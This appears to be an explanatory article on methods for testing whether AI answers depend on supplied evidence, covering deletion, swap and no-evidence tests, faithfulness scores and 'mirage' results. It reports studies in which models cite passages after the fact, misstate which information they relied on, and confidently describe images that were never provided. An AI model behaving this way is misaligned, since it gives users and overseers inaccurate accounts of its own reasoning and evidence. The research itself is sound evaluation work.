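# Training and testing whether model answers depend on the evidence they were given

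## What it means for an answer to depend on its evidence

When an AI model answers a question about supplied material, such as a document or an image, its answer is evidence-dependent if removing the relevant material or changing its content would change the answer.

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions. Many current models also take images. People often give a model material along with a question, such as a contract, a few news articles or an X-ray. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages and adds them to the model's input. All such material is the evidence. The model also has prior knowledge, meaning whatever lets it answer without the evidence: facts memorised in training, regularities in the dataset that the question comes from, or clues in the wording of the question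 and its answer options. Since both sources are available at once, researchers cannot tell from a correct answer alone which of them produced it. To find out, they remove or alter the evidence, run the model again and compare the answers.

### Correct, supported, dependent

Whether an answer is correct, whether the evidence supports it and whether it depends on the evidence are separate questions. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and it is supported if a careful reader would accept it on the strength of the passage. Someone with the passage and a reference answer can judge both from the finished text. Dependence can't be judged from a single output, because it concerns how the model's answer would compare with the one it would have given to a different input.

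*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital; the other only praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have recalled the answer from training and then searched for a passage that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. If the model had cited the night-life document, the answer would still be correct, but the cited text would not support it.

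An answer can also depend on the evidence and still be wrong or unsupported. If a model repeats a false date from a satirical article, the article supports the answer and the answer depends on it, but the date is wrong. If a model misreads a table and reports the figure from the row above, the answer depends on the table, but the table does not support it.

A model's citations don't settle whether its answer depends on the evidence it was given. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead. Across three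 sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims moved to planted words in this way. This shows that a citation can depend on little more than matching words, but it doesn't establish where the answer itself came from.

Asking a model what information it used is not a reliable way to find out what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) instructed eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming the information they had relied on. The models' statements about suggestions from the user scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a measure of accuracy where random guessing scores 0.50.

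The three properties can move in opposite directions. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions about scientific papers while a larger model corrected its output. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but the share of the model's claims that the source paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%, and accuracy on papers edited to support a different answer fell from 44.5% to 39.2%.

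### Three interventions, two readings

Ablation means removing part of the input and running the model again. The part may be a sentence, a retrieved passage or a region of an image. If the answer survives the loss of the passage that supposedly produced it, something else was enough to produce it. (Two standard scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, record what happens to the answer's probability when the supposedly decisive part goes and when only that part stays.)

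Withholding is the extreme case of ablation, in which the model gets the question but none of the evidence. It measures how well the model can answer from prior knowledge alone. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) uses an arithmetic example to show why this baseline matters. Two systems both score 0.60 with the evidence, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The evidence therefore adds 0.50 to the first system's score and 0.10 to the second's, a difference that can't be seen from the 0.60 score alone.

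A swap keeps the question fixed and replaces the evidence with evidence that supports a different answer. This is more demanding than removal because the model has to use the new evidence to reach a particular new answer. A model that becomes less confident whenever text is missing will do well on a removal test without using what the text said.

There are two ways to measure the outcome. The simpler is to check whether the answer changed. The other is to measure how far the probability of the original answer fell, which is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Many researchers use the logarithm of this probability. A model builds an answer piece by piece, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of many factors, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. On this scale, a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 is the same size as a fall from 0.01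 to 0.001, about 2.3 units in natural logarithms.

When a test swaps the answer in the evidence for a different one, a natural measure is the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two answers. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses log P(original) − log P(counterfactual), where P is the probability the model gives each answer. One of its test passages falsely says that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. A positive gap means the model gives the true year a higher probability than the false one, and a negative gap means the reverse.

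The two readings can disagree. If removing the evidence lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.55, that answer is still the model's most likely one, even though the evidence clearly affected its probability. Zhou and colleagues use a test that falls between the two readings and relies on sampled answers. They call a piece of information influential if the model gives the answer that the information points to, but gives it at most once in four fresh attempts without that information. If the model still gives that answer in three or four of the attempts, they call the information non-influential. They treat two out of four as ambiguous and leave those cases unscored.

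### Two questions worked through

A model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and given an encyclopedia passage containing the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Any capable model could answer that without the passage. But if it is asked "What is the Lisbon office's travel budget for next year?" and given a private memo that lists the budget as €41,200, it can only get the figure from the memo. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes a similar contrast by testing its method on edited passages about well-known facts, such as the location of a landmark, and on short passages about invented people and places.

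The ablation removes only the key sentence from the document. In the swap, the encyclopedia passage names Sydney as the capital and the memo gives €57,900. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Input | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "€41,200" | "€57,900" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence intact | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |
| Ablation (key sentence deleted) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Withholding (question only) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
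| Swap | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

For the memo question, every intervention shows that the answer depends on the memo, under every reading of dependence. Withholding the memo lowers the probability of "€41,200" from 0.96 to almost zero, a fall of about 9.2 in log-probability. Ablation lowers it slightly less, because the rest of the memo mentions last year's budget and the model can guess a figure near it. Under the swap, the model reports the new figure.

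In the capital example, the result depends on the intervention. Withholding the passage lowers the probability of "Canberra" by 0.03 (also about 0.03 in log-probability) and leaves the answer unchanged, so this test alone would suggest that the passage made no difference. The swap changes the answer to "Sydney" and moves the log-probability gap between the two cities from 4.6 in favour of Canberra to 1.4 in favour of Sydney. Such a reversal is realistic, since *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models followed fluent passages 96% of the time when those passages contradicted the models' own knowledge. A claim that an answer depends on its evidence therefore means little unless it names the intervention used to test it.

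"Canberra" is an overdetermined answer here because the evidence and the model's prior knowledge would each produce it alone. Withholding the passage shows directly that prior knowledge is enough, since the model has nothing else to draw on. Showing that the passage alone is enough is harder, because nobody can easily remove a memorised fact from a model. The swap gives indirect support. If a passage can lead the model to a false answer that contradicts its prior knowledge, the original passage could presumably have led it to the true one.

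Overdetermined answers are common when people ask about well-known things. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating tests of factual accuracy, sorts cases by the model's knowledge and the retrieved text. It calls a case "redundant" when both are correct and "augmentation" when only the retrieved text has the answer, as in the memo question. It uses "resilience" for cases like the Sydney swap, where the model's knowledge is correct, the retrieved text is wrong, and the answer should not change.

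### Did the model use the evidence?

When an answer is overdetermined, meaning that more than one source would have been enough to produce it, a model may use the evidence it was given even though it would have given the same answer without it. Testing whether the answer changes when the evidence is removed therefore doesn't always show whether the model used the evidence.

On David Lewis's 1973 analysis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. A later version, for chancy events, requires only that its chance would have been much lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Suppose that two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the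 house down, so by Lewis's test neither fire caused the damage. Courts have found this conclusion absurd, according to the encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law*. One remedy in legal theory is to ask whether each fire was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, and each fire was. Reasons for belief can be treated similarly. According to the encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a person who has two good reasons, either of which would have produced the belief alone, holds the belief on the basis of both, provided that the reasons produce it in the normal way.

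If a model gives the same answer when an encyclopedia passage is withheld, it may never have consulted the passage, it may have drawn on both the passage and memory, or it may have copied from the passage when it was available and fallen back on memory only when it was gone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the corresponding point about components inside neural networks. If two components are each sufficient for an effect, disabling them one at a time will miss both. If one is a backup that starts working only once the other has stopped, the same test will find the main component but not the backup.

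Some evidence suggests that models use memory as a backup, relying on it mainly when they have no passage to draw on. *Three Regimes* cites a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues, across six models, that adding a passage to a question led models to disregard the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. If the presence of text suppresses recall, then the run without evidence may rely on recall that the model barely used in the original run.

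Swapping the evidence reveals more than removing it, as another of Lewis's examples shows. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. If the major had been silent, they would still have advanced on the sergeant's order. If the major had given a different order, they would have done something else, whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference. In the Canberra example, the passage plays the major's role. But a swap also creates a conflict that the original input did not contain. It shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, and we need a further assumption to conclude that the model used the same source when they agreed.

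Conversely, an answer can change when a passage is added or removed even though the model never used the passage as a reason for the answer, as the finding about irrelevant passages shows. Zhou and colleagues exclude one such case. If a user's wrong suggestion leads the model to correct it, the suggestion has changed the output, but they do not count it as influential because the final answer is not the one suggested.

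Careful authors therefore claim only that a model's answers depend on its evidence. Zhou and colleagues write that their measure captures "dependence, not internal reliance", and Xia likewise presents his protocol as a measure of behaviour, with no claim about the hidden computation behind an individual answer. For many practical purposes, measuring dependence is enough. A patient whose scan a model has read cares far more about whether a different scan would have produced a different report than about the model's internal processing.

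### When dependence is desirable

What a question is about mostly determines whether its answer should depend on the evidence. Some questions are about the evidence itself, or about something that only the evidence shows, and their answers should depend on it. A summary of a contract should report the notice period in that contract, however unusual, and a model that fills in the customary thirty days has failed even if thirty happens to be right. A model that reports "no fracture" without looking at the scan has failed in the same way, even though it could be right most of the time because that is the most likely finding for many patients. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) points to a related case, documents that update or correct what a model learned in training. The purpose of supplying such a document is to override the model's prior knowledge.

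Fact-checking is a less obvious case, because a claim such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" is about the world, and a model may well have memorised it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) still want the verdict to change to "not enough information" once the supporting sentence is removed. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence does not settle the question. They argue that a fact-checker presents the cited evidence as the justification for its verdict, and that memorised knowledge may be outdated or wrong in ways that readers cannot inspect. In one of their examples, the model kept its verdict after the deletion and cited an unrelated sentence instead. The verdict was true, but the citation would have misled anyone relying on it about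 why to believe the claim.

Dependence on the evidence is most clearly a fault when the document is wrong and the model already has the right answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with two answers that faithfully followed search results, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article, although the model had the right information. Pushing models harder toward the text they are given makes this worse. On questions that the model answered correctly without any context, AdaCAD, a method that applies such a push, returned a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts, compared with 20% for the same kind of reader without it. Xu and colleagues, whose own training method rewards answers that follow edited documents, warn that following altered evidence is not a general sign of trustworthiness, because the evidence may be false or adversarial.

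Always preferring the model's memory also fails, because that memory is reliable only for well-known subjects. So for questions about the world, how much an answer should depend on the document varies with how trustworthy the document is and how reliable the model's memory is on that subject.

Sometimes a user wants the model's answer to be independent of what they told it. Zhou and colleagues consider someone who suggests an answer and asks the model whether it is right. The model's agreement is a second opinion if it would have given that answer anyway, but the user learns nothing if it agrees only because of the suggestion. The response may be worded identically in both cases.

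## Deleting the cited evidence and measuring the change

An erasure test checks a claim about which part of the input, called the rationale, produced a model's answer. The rationale might be a sentence the model cited, a passage a person marked as the supporting text, or the words an explanation method ranked as most important. The tester deletes the rationale and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls.

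### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this procedure into two scores that later work treats as standard. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the text that supports the correct label. If x is the full input, y the answer that the model gives to it, and r the rationale, the scores are:

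comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's probability for its original answer when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a high score means the rationale was not sufficient. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident in its answer after the deletion.

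In the earlier memo example, the probability of "€41,200" was 0.96 with the memo intact and 0.001 without the key sentence, so comprehensiveness is 0.959. If the key sentence alone gives 0.95, sufficiency is 0.01, and both scores are close to ideal. In the encyclopedia example, deleting the key sentence lowered the probability of "Canberra" only from 0.98 to 0.97, so comprehensiveness is 0.01. If the key sentence alone gives 0.98, sufficiency is a perfect 0. A rationale that looks sufficient but almost entirely unnecessary is typical of an overdetermined answer.

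These scores are meaningful only if rationale length is controlled. A rationale consisting of the whole document gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and no other rationale can score much higher on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues therefore limit length when an explanation method scores every word instead of selecting a passage. They keep only the top-scoring words, up to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset.

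### Averaging over several deletion sizes

A single cut-off is still arbitrary, and Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that scores can't be compared between datasets with different cut-offs. The usual remedy is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the fall in the answer's probability over several deletion sizes. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Suppose an answer's probability starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30 as the deletions grow. The falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. The average also includes the starting point, where the fall is zero, so it is 1.37 divided by six, or about 0.23. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way, but the model sees only the top 1%, 5% and so on.

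A score of 0.23 needs a baseline, because deleting half the words of a text at random will also lower the probability of most answers. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute the same scores for random word orders, averaged over ten runs. On claims from FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, deleting words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Ranking the words by the model's attention weights, which many people had read as a record of which words a model relied on, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and the same sufficiency as random order. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly deleted copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014.

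Even with a random baseline, scores from different models may not be comparable. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) calculated the highest score that any order of deletion could achieve. On the same dataset, this maximum averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but well below it for the second. The maximum depends on how many words a model uses and how it combines them, not on whether the rationale is right. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models on these scores. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, so they use an approximate search for long texts.

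### Normalisation, and a change of sign

A cheaper correction asks how much the input could have mattered at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, studied a model that labels Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not. On an empty input the model predicted "no attack". An empty rationale for a "no attack" verdict therefore scored as almost perfectly sufficient, although it contained nothing. Their solution is to measure the "null difference", the fall in probability between the full input and an empty one, and to express the other scores as shares of it:

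normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ (p(y | x) − p(y | empty input))

For a question about a document, the natural counterpart of the empty input is the question without the document. In the memo example, the null difference is about 0.96, so normalisation barely changes the comprehensiveness of 0.959. In the Canberra example, the null difference is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, so normalisation raises the score from 0.01 to a third. The normalised score more fairly describes how much of the passage's contribution came from the key sentence, but when the null difference is this small, a chance shift of 0.01 in either probability changes the result drastically.

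Normalisation also identifies rationales that seem sufficient only because the model can answer without any evidence. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with no passage. If the tester keeps only a sentence about Canberra's climate and the probability is still 0.95, the sentence has contributed nothing. Its normalised sufficiency is therefore the worst possible, even though its original sufficiency score of 0.03 looks excellent.

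Papers score sufficiency in opposite directions, so readers need to check which one is in use. Carton and colleagues subtract the fall in probability from 1, so a high score is good, and they count any rise as a fall of zero. A sufficiency of 0.05 is therefore close to the best score under the original definition and close to the worst under theirs. Zaman and Belinkov keep the original direction, as do Edin and colleagues. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, use the reversed and normalised version and divide each score by the score for a random rationale, so anything above 1 is better than chance. On that scale, BERT, an English model, averaged 1.53 for comprehensiveness. XLM-R, a multilingual model, averaged 1.00 on Chinese text, which means that its supposedly important words mattered no more than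 random ones.

### One passage at a time

Most of the scores above come from models that sort texts into a few categories, and the units deleted are words. With retrieved passages, the simplest procedure is leave-one-out: delete each passage in turn, put it back, and record how much the answer suffers each time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula for a language model:

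score of passage i = log p(Y | all passages, X) − log p(Y | all passages except i, X)

Here X is the question and Y is the model's original response. The tester measures how probable that response is after the deletion, without generating a new one. Ten passages require eleven runs, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the scores at once. The formula also requires access to the model's probabilities. Commercial models available only through an online interface typically do not provide these in the necessary form, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes. For those models, testers have to compare the text of the answers instead.

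Tests that delete a key passage also need a baseline in which a different passage is deleted. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, took 64 questions that a model had earlier answered correctly with a key passage and incorrectly without it. In fresh runs, deleting the key passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. For 59 of the questions, they could also delete a different passage of similar length that did not contain the answer. Accuracy was then 96.0%, compared with 14.7% when the key passage was deleted. Because they chose questions where the key passage had already made a difference, the size of the drop does not measure how often models depend on a passage. The comparison does show that these answers did not fail just because the input was shorter.

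A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after a deletion may have changed by chance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies a model that predicts events from news articles. It removes one article at a time and, to account for chance, compares the resulting shift with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged prompt. Across 1,303 deletions, changes in the forecast were only weakly correlated with changes in the model's written reasoning (0.215).

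Leave-one-out results can also differ sharply from a model's citations. In one *ProvenAI* (2026) test, a model had to say whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two articles that the dataset lists as support. The testers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited articles had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. *ProvenAI* suggests that passages about other American film-makers had made the model's answer more stable. However, removing some of the seven may have changed only the citations, which is a much weaker kind of influence.

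### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

For fact-checking with current language models, the most developed form of the test is Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026. It needs only the model's text output, not its probabilities. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict ("support", "refute" or "not enough information") with the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The tester deletes those sentences and asks about the claim again. If the model cites new sentences, the tester deletes those too. This continues for four rounds, by which point accuracy has usually levelled off.

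All the claims in the test are ones that the full document supports or refutes. Accuracy always means agreement with the annotators' verdict, which they based on the full document. After a deletion the model should abstain, so low accuracy is then the desired result. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ to a₄ the accuracies after each round, the three scores are:

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

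End-State Retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Higher scores are better on all three metrics, despite their names. Immediate Sensitivity is the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion, and End-State Retention is the share lost by the end. Ideal Offset covers all four rounds but does not divide by the starting accuracy, which rewards weak models. A model that starts at 50% accuracy and never changes a verdict scores 0.5, while one that starts at 90% and does the same scores 0.1.

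The results below are percentages on FEVER for models with no special training for the task. The last column gives the share of the annotators' evidence sentences that each model cited before any deletion.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset | Annotated evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 | 69.40 |
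| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 | 70.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 | 65.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 | 66.66 |

Llama's Immediate Sensitivity of 43.79 means that its accuracy fell from 83% to about 47% when the sentences it had cited were deleted. After four rounds of deletion, it still matched the annotators' verdict on about 27% of the claims. Gemini's accuracy fell to about 20% after one round and 1% after four. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the four models at the start, was among the least sensitive to the deletions. These are all small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

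Accuracy could also fall because a model switches from "support" to "refute", which would be guessing and not abstention. Deng and colleagues checked for this and found that such reversals were rare, at most 2.98% for any model and dataset. (They also use the same kind of deletion to train a model, a method they call REAL, and a model trained in this way can be expected to do well on the test.)

### Why a verdict can survive

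Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts largely to memorised knowledge. This is plausible for Llama on FEVER, because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which language models see in training, and more than a quarter of the verdicts survive four rounds of deletion. Llama has less memorised knowledge to draw on for SciFact's specialised scientific claims. It is about as insensitive to the first deletion there, with a score of 47.72, but its verdicts eventually change, giving an End-State Retention of 93.25.

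But a low Immediate Sensitivity doesn't show by itself that the model used prior knowledge. The model may have cited the wrong sentence, so that deleting it leaves the real evidence in place. This cannot explain most of Llama's result, since Llama cited at least one annotated sentence for about 92% of its correct verdicts on FEVER. A more serious possibility is that the document contained other supporting sentences. The four models cited only 65% to 70% of the annotated evidence, so roughly a third of it remained after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotators did not try to mark every supporting sentence.

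Repeating the deletion helps with this, because a model that switches to a second supporting sentence will lose that one in the next round. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 27% after one round and about 4% after four, as one would expect if many of the verdicts that survived the first round had rested on leftover evidence. However, models sometimes keep a verdict while citing nothing, or cite sentence numbers that do not exist. Then there is nothing to delete, and any remaining evidence is never removed.

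Deng and colleagues also checked Llama's internal state for signs that it was relying on memory. They compared its state after each deletion with its state when it had only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. On three of four datasets, the state moved further toward this general-knowledge state as more sentences were deleted, though on SciFact the measure of alignment rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. Some movement in this direction is expected whatever the model is doing, because deleting sentences makes the input more like one with no document.

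### When passages stand in for each other

Redundant evidence is a problem for every test that deletes one thing at a time. Edin and colleagues give a toy model that makes the difficulty exact. It has four inputs, each present or absent, and its output is

0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

With all four inputs present, the output is 1.0. Deleting any one of them leaves it at 1.0 because the other input in its pair is enough, so leave-one-out scores all four at zero even though the output depends only on them. Deleting x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output to 0.3. If each "or" becomes "and", deleting x₁ or x₂ alone lowers the output by 0.7, and leave-one-out overstates their combined effect by counting the same loss twice.

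In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) looked for such interactions in retrieval-augmented generation. They used HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and gave each model five retrieved passages. They then chose one passage, preferably one that the model reported using and that the dataset lists as support. They removed it, replaced it with an unhelpful passage, or added a second copy. The unhelpful passage supports no rival answer, so this replacement is not a swap.

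| Change to the chosen passage | Qwen-3 8B, share correct | GPT-5.2, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.690 |
| Removed | 0.285 | 0.480 |
| Replaced | 0.270 | 0.490 |
| Duplicated | 0.585 | 0.670 |

Replacing a passage lowered accuracy about as much as removing it, even though the model still had five passages, so the lost content mattered more than the shorter input. Duplicating a passage didn't change Qwen's accuracy, but it slightly changed which passages the model reported using. Qwen answered 22% of the questions correctly with no passages, so losing one well-chosen passage removed most of the accuracy gained from retrieval.

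For the 51 questions where both supporting passages were among the five, Jain and Vedam removed the two passages separately and then together. They scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered the score by 0.205 on average and removing the other lowered it by 0.186, but removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the two separate losses combined. In 13.7% of the questions, the score fell only when both passages were removed. One question asked for a series of books that the model could identify from an article on *Animorphs* or from one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model gave the right series with either article missing and a different series with both missing. In these cases the passages behave more like substitutes, as in Edin and colleagues' "or" model, although Jain and Vedam call such passages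 complementary.

The averages exaggerate how common this is. Compared with whichever single removal did more harm on each question, the joint removal did only 0.046 more damage on average. It was worse than both single removals in just 19.6% of the questions. In most of the others, the answer depended mainly on one passage and the second added little, so removing each passage in turn would have identified the important one. The sample is also small, and 13.7% of 51 questions is only seven.

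Redundancy is more common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about reports, papers and slides that often run to dozens of pages. In one report, the figure that answers a question about election "mudslinging" appears in a chart on page 7, in the text beside it, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the place annotators had marked, and a check by human reviewers suggested that the true share was closer to a third. Among questions about financial reports, the share was just over half.

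They then covered the marked location with a grey box and asked the questions again, always leaving a copy of the fact elsewhere in the input. Across four models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering only the marked location would not have revealed that the answer depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of the answers. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap between covering the marked location and covering every known copy is large for all four.

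Yuan and colleagues conclude that testers should distinguish whether one location is necessary from whether the answer depends on the fact. Deleting a single location correctly tests whether that location is necessary, even when copies exist, but the result should not be taken to show whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither kind of deletion shows which copy the model read. The distinction matters because some systems withhold an answer if deleting the cited region doesn't change it. If the model had cited the marked locations, this rule would have rejected 86% of one model's correct answers where a copy existed, compared with 16% where the marked location was the only source.

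The obvious remedy is to find all the copies and delete them together. Deleting every block of text that contains the key number or phrase removes the answer, but most of what it deletes is not a copy, because numbers such as "41%" recur with unrelated meanings. Yuan and colleagues instead had a model check whether each candidate block states the same fact. This check closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy, while covering a third as much of the page as the simpler rule. It still missed about half of the pages that held a copy.

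## Withholding all the evidence to see what models answer without it

When testers withhold all the evidence, they don't need to search for hidden copies of a fact, because any correct answer must come from prior knowledge or luck. The model's accuracy in this condition is the no-evidence baseline.

Such baselines became common in 2017 and 2018. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a well-known set of questions about photographs in 2017 because models could answer many of them from the wording alone. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing.

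### Where correct blind answers come from

A blind answer, one given without the evidence, can be right because the model already knows the fact. Open-ended questions show this best, since a random guess is almost never right. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about pictures of Polish life and tried to make each one unanswerable without its picture. The best model they tested still answered 12% of the open-ended questions correctly when they removed the pictures.

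The model may also have seen the test itself. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, are often public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that Gemini-3-Pro answered more questions correctly without images when the prompt named the benchmark the questions came from. The name contains no information about any image, so the model was probably using something it had learned about the benchmark in training. It could have learned the answers or the habits of the people who wrote the questions, and this experiment can't separate the two.

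Answer options can reveal which one is correct, for instance when only one is plausible. Kołos and colleagues tested this by removing the question and leaving the picture and the options. Six leading model configurations still chose the right option for 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45% to 66% when they could read the question. The researchers presented each question several times with the options in rotated order and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. Random guessing would achieve this for 0.4% of the questions, so luck explains almost none of the models' scores.

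Finally, a model can answer some questions correctly without the evidence because some answers are common. In one test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a model that received no images answered "no" to every yes/no question and scored 50%. If 80% of the scans in a medical test were normal, a model that always reported "normal" would score 80%.

Only some of this prior knowledge is useful outside the test, but the no-evidence baseline counts all of it. A memorised fact about Polish architecture will help a tourist who photographs a building, while a leaked answer or a badly written option only raises the test score.

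### Mirage: questions about images that are not there

In a study published in March 2026, Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. On average, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt in more than 60% of their responses. One gave the number of a Texas licence plate, and another located a stroke in the left half of a brain. The researchers call such a description a mirage. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and Haque, 2026) later reported mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models.

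These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging the missing image. *Hearsay* (2026) describes responses in which the model says in prose that there is no image but still enters a diagnosis in the diagnosis field. For one type of patient, 66% of a Claude model's invented diagnoses were of this kind. Software that extracts only the diagnosis would miss the warning in the prose.

A mirage is a problem whether or not the answer is right, but benchmarks record only whether it is right. Asadi and colleagues therefore tested four frontier models of the time (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological and three were general. They define the mirage score as:

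mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

They also trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored all the frontier models, which were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written.

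This result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision, but weaker evidence about the frontier models. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Its success shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without seeing the images, but not how the frontier models got their scores.

### Guessing, or assuming that an image is present

In the main experiment, Asadi and colleagues prompted the models to answer from the image and never mentioned that it was missing. They then ran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks with a prompt that also disclosed the image's removal and requested a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions in 30 subjects, the model did better without the disclosure in 23 subjects, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2.

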